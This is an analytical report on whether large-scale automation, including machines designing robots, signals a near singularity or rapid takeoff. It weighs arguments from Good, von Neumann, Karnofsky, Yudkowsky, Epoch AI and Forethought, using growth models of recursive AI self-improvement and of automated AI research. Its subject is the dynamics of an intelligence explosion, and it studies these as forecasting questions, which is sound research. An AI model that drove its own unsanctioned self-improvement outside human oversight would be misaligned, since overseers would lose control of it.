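# Would large-scale automation mean that a technological singularity or rapid takeoff is near?

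## The claim and the terms it uses

A technological singularity, loosely defined, is a period of technical change too fast for people to follow. In growth models, the term refers more narrowly to the point at which a quantity such as economic output would become infinite in finite time. The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to spread the idea, and both tied it to advances in computing. Other technologists, including Gordon Moore of Intel, have doubted that a singularity of any kind will happen.

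People often infer that a singularity must be near because machines can do a great deal of human work, or soon will. Summers-Stay and Erusian (2019), in *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?*, who started from opposed positions, arrived at a demanding version of this inference. They expected new jobs to keep replacing old ones until AI can pick up a new job as quickly and cheaply as a person can, and "that would be the Singularity". Looser versions require much less of AI.

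A narrower form of the inference is that once machines can design robots with no human help, a singularity must be close. Robot design here means choosing a robot's body, actuators (the motors and other parts that move it), sensors and control software, and planning how to make and test it. This narrower inference is more a popular belief than a worked-out position. GlobalSpec's *Who Will Design the Next Robots?* (2008), a short blog post, comes close to it by quoting an imaginary Charles Darwin from one of Kurzweil's books, who remarks that machines more intelligent than people should be able to design their own next generation. But that remark starts from superior intelligence and infers the ability to design, and the robot claim reverses this inference. Newspapers present the idea even more vaguely, and the World Economic Forum's *Is it dangerous to have robots evolving by themselves?*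 (2015) complains that people often describe each new piece of robot research as a step towards the Terminator films.

### Partial and full automation

Full automation of a task or an occupation means that machines do it without human help, at least as well and as cheaply as people. Anything less is partial automation. The cost condition matters as much as the other two because a machine that does a job at ten times a worker's wage will rarely be used outside the laboratory.

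Automating tasks is also different from automating jobs. A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over only some of them. A robot engineer might pick motors, write control code, negotiate with suppliers and find out why a prototype failed. If software does the first two, the engineer still has a job and probably handles more designs. This distinction alone greatly changes estimates of how much work machines could take over. Summers-Stay and Erusian compare a 2013 estimate by Frey, that about half of American jobs could be automated within a few decades, with a reply by Arntz and colleagues, who estimated 9 percent after allowing for differences between jobs within one profession and for jobs changing as the tools change.

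In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. That is a very high bar, but it excludes work that requires physical presence, such as plumbing and nursing, so an economy could have AGI without fully automating all work.

### The farming counterexample

The loosest version of the claim is that a singularity must be near once machines have taken over most of the work people do. This version has already failed once, in American farming. *Composition of the U.S. Labor Force over History*, a page of figures taken from Beniger, gives farming's share of the labour force as 87 percent in 1800 and 73 percent in 1820. Carter, Gartner, Haines and colleagues' *Historical Statistics of the United States* (2006) gives 72 percent for 1820. strategy+business' *US Farms Still Feed the World But Farm Jobs Dwindle* gives 41 percent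 for 1900, 21.5 percent for 1930, 4 percent for 1970 and 1.9 percent for 2000. Tractors and combines, with help from better seeds, fertilisers and pesticides, removed nearly all of what had been most people's work, but no takeoff followed.

People moved into other work that machines could not yet do. Farming shrank as a share of both the economy and the workforce, as the USDA Economic Research Service records, so further gains in farming added less and less to total output. Summers-Stay and Erusian note similar changes on a smaller scale elsewhere. Manufacturing fell from nearly 40 percent of American employment during the Second World War to under 10 percent, and housework fell from 60 hours a week in 1900 to 15. They also note that output per person in Western countries has risen from under $1,000 a year before the year 1000 to about $50,000, as if each person now had 49 robots at work,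 and that roughly the same share of people have jobs.

This refutes little beyond the loosest version of the claim. Displaced farm workers could move to other jobs, but full automation of all work would by definition leave no jobs to move to. Farm mechanization also did not automate the design of better machines.

### The robot claim, step by step

That missing loop, machines improving machines, is what the narrow claim adds. Written out, it goes like this:

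1. Machines design robots without human help.
2. The new robots, or their designs, improve the machines that do the designing.
3. Each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.
4. Nothing outside the loop holds it back.
5. So a takeoff is close.

An observer would see only the first step on the day robot design became fully automatic. The argument depends on the three later steps, and each can fail even if the steps before it hold.

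The step that people most easily overlook is improving the designers. A program that designs better legs does not become a better designer by doing so. University of Cambridge's *How we built a robot that can evolve* describes an experiment in which a "mother" robot invented and assembled hundreds of small "children", all too simple to become mothers. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work better.

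A closed loop can still stop producing gains. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, applied to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20 percent gain and the next 3 percent, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. He reserves "recursive" for a system that also improves its ability to improve itself, and he knew of none when he wrote. He also summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if each AI can build a slightly more capable one, enough generations lead to superintelligence. Chalmers explicitly assumes that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. In the economics of research, the corresponding quantity is the returns to software research, which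 is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

Tasks outside the loop can also limit the pace of progress. Suppose a new robot takes ten weeks to design and forty to build and test. Software that cuts the design time to zero shortens the round from fifty weeks to forty, and better software cannot shorten it further. Building and testing are a bottleneck task in this example, meaning one that production needs and that doing more of the other tasks cannot replace. The elasticity of substitution is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcest input limits output, however plentiful the others become.

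A rapid takeoff is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, or to explosive growth, within months or a few years. Explosive growth means world output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent rate. Two feedback loops might produce a takeoff. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement, and it could in principle happen inside data centres. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth of physical production, as automated factories and robots make more factories and robots. "Rapid" describes how long a takeoff lasts and "near" describes how soon it starts, so an argument that a takeoff would be rapid does not show that it is near.

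### Good and von Neumann

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the looping argument its best-known form. In a lecture for IBM, printed as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he supposed a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. An "explosion" would then "clearly occur", machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. In this account, wide automation is a result of the explosion. Good also thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to the critical size, in which case the world would move from poor machines to many excellent ones after only "a very short transition period". He guessed that a useful artificial brain would arrive in 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. This guess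 was conditional on someone building one within a hundred years of 1959, which he thought more likely than not.

The second version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), is tighter. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

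Good argues that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. The robot claim depends on the converse, that a machine better than people at designing robots would also be better at everything else. This does not follow, because a program may be excellent at laying out joints and motors but useless at the rest of science. Anyone who applies Good's conclusion to robot design has to show separately that designing robots unaided takes something close to the general ability he assumed.

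In lectures given in December 1949, a decade before Good's, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make something more complicated than itself. The lectures appear in von Neumann and Burks' *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Experience with machine tools suggested that it could not, because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. An automaton that builds another must also contain a full description of it and the rules for building it. But living things descend from much simpler ancestors.

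Von Neumann's solution was a design on paper. One automaton, A, builds whatever a coded description specifies. Another, B, copies descriptions. A controller, C, has B make two copies of the description and has A build from one of them. C then attaches the other copy to the finished product and releases the product. Given a description of A, B and C together, this assembly makes a working copy of itself, including the description. If the description also covers another machine, D, the assembly makes D as well. A random change in D's part of the description passes to the offspring, so the lineage can evolve. Von Neumann concluded that below a critical size, which he guessed at millions of simple parts, automata can make only simpler automata. Above that size, the process "can become explosive", with each generation more complex than the last.

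He got there by assuming a practically unlimited supply of ready-made parts within reach and setting aside the question of fuel and energy. So the result shows that it is logically possible for machines to make more complex machines, but not how quickly they could do it when raw materials have to be mined. His automata also improve through random changes rather than by deliberately improving their successors, as Good's machine does. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch stood somewhere between them in 1952. *A passage from McCulloch (1952) that nearly suggests Good's intelligence explosion* reproduces lines in which he gave the self-copying machine the capacity to learn, so that it could make other machines better adapted to their surroundings.

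### Exponential and singular growth

Good and von Neumann both wrote of explosions, but neither gave a rate. The rate matters a great deal, because a process can reinforce itself forever without approaching a singularity.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant. An economy that grows by 3.5 percent a year doubles about every 20 years. Growth reaches a singularity when the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years.

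| Doublings so far | Size (start = 1) | Years, constant doubling time | Years, each doubling 10% shorter | Years, each doubling half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 38 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 60 | 54 | 35 |
| 5 | 32 | 100 | 82 | 38.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 200 | 130 | 39.96 |
| Infinitely many | infinite | never | 200 | 40 |

The economy in the fourth column is also headed for a singularity, two centuries away, but for the first 40 years it is hard to distinguish from the steadily growing one beside it. Doubling times can also shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. If they are 20 years, then a half, a third and a quarter of that, and so on, growth speeds up forever but the total time has no upper limit. Very fast growth doesn't imply a singularity either. Output that rises by 30 percent a year doubles every 2.6 years, and if the rate holds steady the growth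 is exponential, though the distinction might not matter to people living through it. No real economy produces infinite output, so by the singular date the model must have broken down and some limit outside it must have taken over.

### Cause, sign and precondition

"Automation means a takeoff is near" can express three different beliefs, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

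Someone may mean that automation is a cause of takeoff. If so, removing some of the automation, for example by banning all robot-design software, should delay the takeoff. Good's 1965 argument is causal in this sense, because machines designing better machines drives the intelligence explosion.

Automation may instead be a sign that a takeoff is near, even if it doesn't help cause one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that if people could make machines equal to themselves, more intelligent ones would follow "shortly thereafter". The essay lists automation "replacing higher- and higher-level jobs" among the symptoms of an approaching singularity. How much weight to give this symptom depends on how much more likely it is if a takeoff is near than if it is not, and on how probable the takeoff was beforehand. Good insisted that every practical inference should take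 both into account.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeoff within ten years is 10 percent, and then machines begin to design robots unaided. If that was 90 percent likely with a takeoff near and 60 percent likely without one, the chance of a takeoff rises to 14 percent. If it was only 9 percent likely without one, the chance rises to 53 percent. The whole dispute over the sign reading is about that second likelihood, the chance that robot design would be automated even with no takeoff near. Good's conjecture of 1959 would make it low, since it holds that machines are hardly useful until they are nearly at the critical size. Several decades of very useful computers with no explosion are evidence against that conjecture.

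A precondition is weaker than either. An AI-driven takeoff requires electricity, but people had electricity for well over a century without a takeoff. Meeting a precondition removes an obstacle but may provide almost no evidence about timing, though an unmet one is strong evidence that the event is not yet due. Automated robot design might well be a precondition for an industrial explosion, which could hardly get far if people had to design every new machine. An intelligence explosion seems much less likely to require it, since it would run on computers that people had already built.

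## The case that wide automation needs AI close to takeoff

Some writers think that machines able to replace nearly all workers, and to keep them replaced, would need such broad abilities that they could probably do AI research too, or would soon be able to. If so, wide automation would be a sign that takeoff is near, even if it did nothing to cause it. By contrast, the machines that replaced most American farm workers brought no takeoff because they could do only farm work.

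### Karnofsky's argument from unemployment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* by supposing that AI makes truck drivers unnecessary. In his example, more than 3 million Americans lose their jobs but find other ones, as displaced workers have done through centuries of automation. When Karnofsky wrote, American unemployment was 5 to 6 percent, about the same as fifty years earlier.

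To keep those drivers permanently out of work, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task anyone would pay for. Karnofsky thinks many jobs would be hard to take from them. They could care for people who want human company, do intricate work with their hands, interview their neighbours, or produce training data on whatever AI still does badly. They might even go back to farming, if richer customers want food from small, picturesque farms. Some of these jobs could pay well, because automation elsewhere would leave more money to spend on them. So if low-skilled workers could not find any paid work, machines would have to be able to do everything that, say, 10 percent of people can do. That might take human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social skill.

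Karnofsky then asks how far such machines would be from AI that can do everything today's successful scientists and engineers do. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he calls the latter PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Computers already help with research, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit. Some of its ideas would be better and cheaper ways to make more PASTA, and the extra copies would have more ideas. Karnofsky thinks that being as good as people at making more PASTA could be enough for explosive progress, even if PASTA did not make itself more intelligent.

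He doubts that decades would separate the two kinds of AI. He sees "a solid chance" that PASTA would come first, because research requires less motor control and social contact than many low-paid jobs do. He says this is an intuition and accepts that it may be wrong.

"Essentially every task" is a little too strong. An employer replaces a worker when the machine is cheaper than any wage the worker could live on, and that can happen while the worker is still better at some things. Scott Alexander's *Technological Unemployment* (2018) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on England's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924. All of them could have kept working at some wage, but it would not have paid for their feed. Engines displaced them without matching everything a horse can do. But Karnofsky's conclusion mostly holds, because people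 can do thousands of kinds of paid work and horses can do only a few. Machines would need to handle an enormous range of work to displace people in the same way.

### Yudkowsky's version

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a related argument in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), when many people blamed automation for the slow recovery of jobs after the 2008 recession. He described a toy economy in which a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so 30 units make 10 of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, some workers move to buns and the same 30 units make 15 of each. People eat more and nobody is out of work. Yudkowsky thought that if displaced workers were no longer finding jobs, the cause was something other than automation, perhaps monetary policy or labour regulation.

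A commenter objected that some people are already not worth hiring at any wage, because one careless worker in a complicated production process can cost far more than he produces. Yudkowsky called this the most impressive argument for that view he had seen. He still wanted to know why earlier economies had found work for such people, for example in laundries, and he did not think automation alone could explain the change. If the commenter was right, a lot of lasting unemployment could come well before AI that can do everything.

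For the distant future, Yudkowsky considered a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines at first raise wages and later replace workers. He thought this required AI to improve slowly through the human range, from an IQ of 70 to 80 to 90, making more people unemployable at each step. He did not expect AI to improve that way. His answer to whether AI would eventually cause mass unemployment was "a moderately strong 'No'".

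He argues that automating most human labour should take advanced general AI, and that companies' slowness to adopt new technology would not hold back an AI that is rewriting its own source code. So, he concludes, the AI would far surpass human level before its weaker predecessors had spread widely enough to crowd people out of the economy.

The argument depends mostly on its second part, because without fast self-improvement, the need for general AI is compatible with Hanson's slow climb. Good had imagined an explosion starting with a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky thought this was much more than an explosion needs, since an AI could be very good at computer science and still be poor at manipulating people. As a practical upper limit on the ability needed, he proposed an AI with von Neumann's ability,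 running faster and in parallel. At the other extreme, natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, though by a naive estimate it had to search through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms to do it. He guessed that the threshold lay somewhere in between, well above an improved optimising compiler but significantly below the fast von Neumann. If he is right, an explosion could start while people still hold most jobs.

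### Mass unemployment as a late sign

If Karnofsky is right, lasting mass unemployment would arrive around the same time as PASTA or later, while if Yudkowsky is right, it would probably never arrive. Both would expect unemployment to stay low until quite late, so low unemployment is very weak evidence about how far off a takeoff is. Replacing every truck driver would also be weak evidence, since the drivers would find other work whether PASTA was two years away or fifty. Lasting mass unemployment would be much better evidence, but on these accounts it would come too late to serve as a warning.

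Full automation in the technical sense might not cause unemployment either. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked when every occupation could be fully automated. It told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore any advantage of simply being human, as in jury service. By that definition, every occupation could be automatable while millions of people still worked as carers because the people they cared for preferred humans.

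### The general engineer

The argument from generality is also the strongest argument for the robot claim. An engineer who builds robots to order has to do everything from asking what the customer needs to finding out why the prototype keeps falling over. The next commission might be for a machine that works underwater or inside a patient. Software that could complete any such commission unaided, as well and as cheaply as a human team, would be something like a general engineer rather than a narrow tool. It could probably do AI engineering too, which uses many of the same skills, including writing code, running experiments and tracking down failures.

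In this form the claim is quite plausible, but automated robot design would then be a late sign of takeoff too. AI engineers can run most of their experiments on computers, while robot engineers have to build things and wait to see whether they break. AI engineering would therefore probably be automated before robot engineering, which makes it the better early sign of a takeoff.

The inference also depends on the field being open-ended. Yudkowsky noted that genetic algorithms, which improve designs by mutation and selection, could already produce interesting radio antennas in 2013, though automated design in general still fell far short of human design. Designing those antennas therefore didn't require general engineering ability. Karnofsky imagines that developers might build PASTA by training different AIs for different roles, one of which is designing and critiquing blueprints and manufacturing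 processes. A system trained only for that role could be as narrow as the antenna program.

### The order in which machines take over work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, expects nearly the opposite order from Karnofsky's. Its *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of a researcher's job isn't abstract reasoning. It goes through 14 tasks that an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely. Epoch AI estimates that only 6 of the 14 need only abstract reasoning, and just 1 of the 5 most important. To fully automate research, AI would also have to operate equipment, coordinate with people and keep long projects on course. By the time it could do all that, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs. So Epoch AI expects automation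 to be widespread and highly visible in the lead-up to a takeoff, with AI replacing workers over several years or even decades.

If Epoch AI is right, wide automation would be a better warning sign than if Karnofsky is right, because it would come before the takeoff. But it might come decades before, and people who say that a singularity must be near usually mean sooner than that.

Medical science is a favourable example for Epoch AI, though. An intelligence explosion needs AI that can do AI research, and AI researchers, unlike medical scientists, rarely handle toxic materials. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, also published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) expects machines to take over software engineering and the abstract reasoning parts of AI research early, and the jobs of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

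Recent evidence from inside the field fits his order. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They broadly expected AI to become more capable at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading AI companies. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), those companies are now close to handing over the execution of AI research entirely, including most of the coding and the filtering of training data. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human labour. The automation is still partial. Anthropic estimates that AI at least "collaborates" on more than 90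 percent of its research work, but collaboration is level 3 on a scale where only level 5 means full autonomy.

### Human skill as a guide to what machines find hard

Karnofsky suspects that many people expect machines to replace unskilled workers first and scientists last because they anthropomorphize AI, assuming it will find the same things easy and hard as people do. The history of automation gives him some support. Alexander describes how middle-paid work such as record-keeping and metalworking suffered most, while the best-paid and worst-paid jobs held up because machines could neither discover new physics nor carry a parcel up the stairs.

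Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that computers easily do things people find hard, like logic, and struggle with things people find easy, like seeing and walking. Erdil explains it by evolution. Natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so nearly everyone is superb at them and hardly anyone notices. Abstract reasoning is recent and poorly optimised, so people differ widely in how well they do it. As a rough guide, he suggests that the larger the gap between the best people and the median person with the same training, the sooner machines should take over a task. Research has a large gap, so it should be automated early. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds the same idea into a model of economic growth by making physical tasks much more expensive to automate than cognitive ones.

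The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find both groups boring and leave them out, and the tasks that remain make it look as if there is a paradox. He also notes that computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until deep learning transformed it around 2012. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, while reasoning could stay hard in fields like law, where an AI can't get immediate and accurate feedback on millions of attempts as it can in chess.

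Narayanan's criticism weakens both sides' arguments. If nobody can predict which tasks will be hard for machines, nobody has good grounds for expecting scientists to be automated last, but Karnofsky also has less reason to expect research to be automated first. The criticism also weakens his claim that the two kinds of AI are close together. He argues mainly that a gap of decades would be odd, which is true if machines progress step by step from tasks humans find easy to tasks humans find hard. If they don't progress that way, a long gap in either direction is possible.

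### Many narrow systems

Machines might also do most work even if none of them has general intelligence. RethinkX, a think tank that expects AI and robots to disrupt labour soon, says that automation depends only on whether machines can perform the tasks, and that employers can use robots well before their AI can handle every situation alone. Karnofsky has little reason to object in principle, since he defines PASTA as one system or a collection of them and says it could be narrower than AGI.

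This objection succeeds against the claim that automating most of today's jobs requires general AI. Ten thousand specialised programs could drive trucks, keep accounts and answer phones without any of them being good at AI research. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2013, noting that ordinary software and the internet had affected many more jobs than AI had.

The possibility of automating the economy with many narrow systems does much less to weaken the claim that lasting unemployment would require AI close to takeoff. Displaced workers move into new kinds of work, and someone has to build a new narrow system for each kind. If people build those systems, that work employs many people, and workers elsewhere keep their new jobs until systems are built to do them. If machines build the systems fast enough to keep up with workers' moves into new jobs, those machines are already automating a good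 part of AI research. Many narrow systems could therefore produce a heavily automated economy without takeoff being near, but it is hard to see how they could permanently replace everyone unless something much more general was producing them.

### A rising tide

The argument from generality is easiest to believe if a single system suddenly becomes able to do everything. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", which are abrupt jumps in ability on a narrow group of tasks, or as a "rising tide" of steady improvement on many tasks at once. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations of AI's work from people experienced in those jobs. They found little sign of crashing waves. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half,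 AI models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in mid-2024 and more than 70 percent of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030.

The broad tide counts against the picture of thousands of unrelated programs, because we would expect it if the same general systems were getting better at everything. It also means that automation may not become "wide" on any particular day. The study's standard was minimally sufficient quality, and an accountant whose software fails one time in ten still has to check everything. The study also doesn't cover physical work. Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a review of the debate about AI and jobs, describes one camp that expects AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour within about a decade and another that expects gradual displacement. If the second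 camp is right, machines could do most of today's work long before they can do all of it.

### The last one percent

Karnofsky regards this last part as the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he imagines AI that automates 99 percent of what science and technology need, but perhaps can't run the experiments it proposes, or can't get regulators' permission to run them. The remaining 1 percent could hold back everything else. Even fully automated research might have to wait for real experiments to finish. He adds that experts who forecast when machines will do "every task" may be picturing slightly weaker AI, which would have a much smaller effect. He accepts all of this as "about right" and concedes that he has not shown how each step of research could be automated.

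He replies that extreme automation need not extend to the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to develop ever more efficient computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Each of these activities could help the others expand, so the supply of energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively even while people still worked as hairdressers and trial lawyers.

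The reply greatly shortens the list of things to automate, but it leaves some of the hardest ones on it. Karnofsky expected PASTA to come early partly because research needs less physical skill, but mines and factories need a great deal. The reply also weakens the link between wide automation and takeoff. If automating a few industries is enough, a takeoff could begin while most people still go to work, and the share of jobs automated would not show how close it was.

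## The case that automated AI research starts a takeoff by itself

Karnofsky's reply reduces the range of work that machines would have to take over before a takeoff. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, reduce it to AI development alone. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that the first AI systems able to do all of this work might produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, even without additional computer chips.

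On this view, automating AI research matters more than automating other jobs because the research can increase the supply of AI researchers. A machine that drives trucks increases the supply of transport, but more transport does not make the machine drive better. If automated researchers halve the computing power a system needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and all of them can look for the next improvement.

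### The software loop

The argument uses a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, or how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers make progress only 41 percent faster. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ · E^λ / A^β, so if β is above zero and the number of human researchers is fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises.

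Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. The amount of research effort is then the number of chips times the efficiency of the software running on them, so E = C · A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, and A becomes infinite in finite time. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last.

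Suppose efficiency is doubling every year when AI takes over the research. If λ−β is positive, the singularity comes 1/(0.693 × (λ−β)) years later.

| Doublings of efficiency | Years if λ−β = 0.5 | Years if λ−β = 0.1 | Years if λ−β = 0 | Years if λ−β = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 10 | 14.4 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 10.8 | 20 | 43.3 |
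| Infinitely many | 2.9 | 14.4 | never | never |

If the difference is 0.5, each doubling takes 29 percent less time than the one before, and the singularity comes after about 2.9 years. If it is 0.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time, and the singularity comes after about 14.4 years. If it is −0.1, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer.

The starting speed matters too, because replacing human researchers with AI might make progress much faster even before any compounding. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, allow for anything from a twofold to a hundredfold speedup over the changeover, which might itself take months or decades. If progress started ten times as fast as in the table, every figure in it would be a tenth as large. Even with λ−β at −0.1, ten doublings would then take about 17 months. Ten doublings are roughly a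 thousandfold gain, which Davidson and colleagues estimate is about as large as the step from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. So progress could be very fast for a while even if λ is less than β, though it would keep slowing down.

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Davidson and his co-authors use it for the returns to software research, λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 when λ equals β. But if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5 and Davidson's is 2. The returns alone don't determine when the singularity comes. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the returns are also 2, but the singularity in the example comes after 14.4 years instead of 2.9.

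### Estimates of the returns

Nobody can measure the closed loop directly, because AI has not yet done all of AI research, but past growth rates give some evidence about the ratio. If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, the equation requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. The returns, λ/β, therefore equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. If efficiency had doubled every year while effort doubled every 18 months, the returns would be 1.5. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this calculation as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode.

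Estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite Epoch AI's estimates of 0.8 to 3.5 for various areas of AI. They also cite *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, in which Davidson and Houlden put the returns at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for kinds of progress other than efficiency. Davidson and Houlden draw heavily on the same estimates as Eth and Davidson, those of Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), so these findings are not independent. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of being strong enough to accelerate by itself.

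The historical record also comes from human research teams, which grew by hiring. A company with automated researchers might go from thousands of workers to millions of copies, and λ could be lower when so many work in parallel, which would reduce the returns.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes the more basic complaint that the standard equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly says that because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

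Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks, and extra work on one cannot easily make up for too little on another. Progress raises both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, but the tasks left to people slow the research down. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough, because the slower one limits the overall pace. People always keep some of the tasks in this model, but an explosion can still happen if their share shrinks quickly.

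To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli ran simulations that varied every input within its range of uncertainty, 49 percent produced an explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of about ten, so we would learn a great deal by measuring that rate better.

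The model covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments and for training new systems, so the 49 percent figure is not the chance of a takeoff.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equation for dA/dt also assumes that every improvement starts contributing to the next one instantly. Ord points out that AI improves in steps, because people or AIs have to design a system, build it and put it to work before it can help with its successor. He calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A can't become infinite in that time.

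A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord gives two examples to show that a small difference in how fast they shrink can decide the outcome. If the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first, the total time has no upper limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 as long, the total is finite, and a singularity follows even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

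Growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching a singularity. Suppose A starts at 2 and each generation adds A² to it. A grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 in four generations, but it remains finite at every later date. The corresponding continuous equation, dA/dt = A², does reach infinity in finite time. Some other continuous equations grow faster than every exponential without a singularity. One is dA/dt = A · log(A), which might apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. Ord notes that Kurzweil preferred this equation because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

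How short a generation can be depends partly on training time, which Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put at about three months for a new leading model. In the fastest column of the table, the first four doublings take about 2.2 years, which leaves less than nine months, the length of three training runs, for all the later ones. The equation might describe the sixteenfold rise from the first four doublings well enough, but it could hardly stay accurate for long after that.

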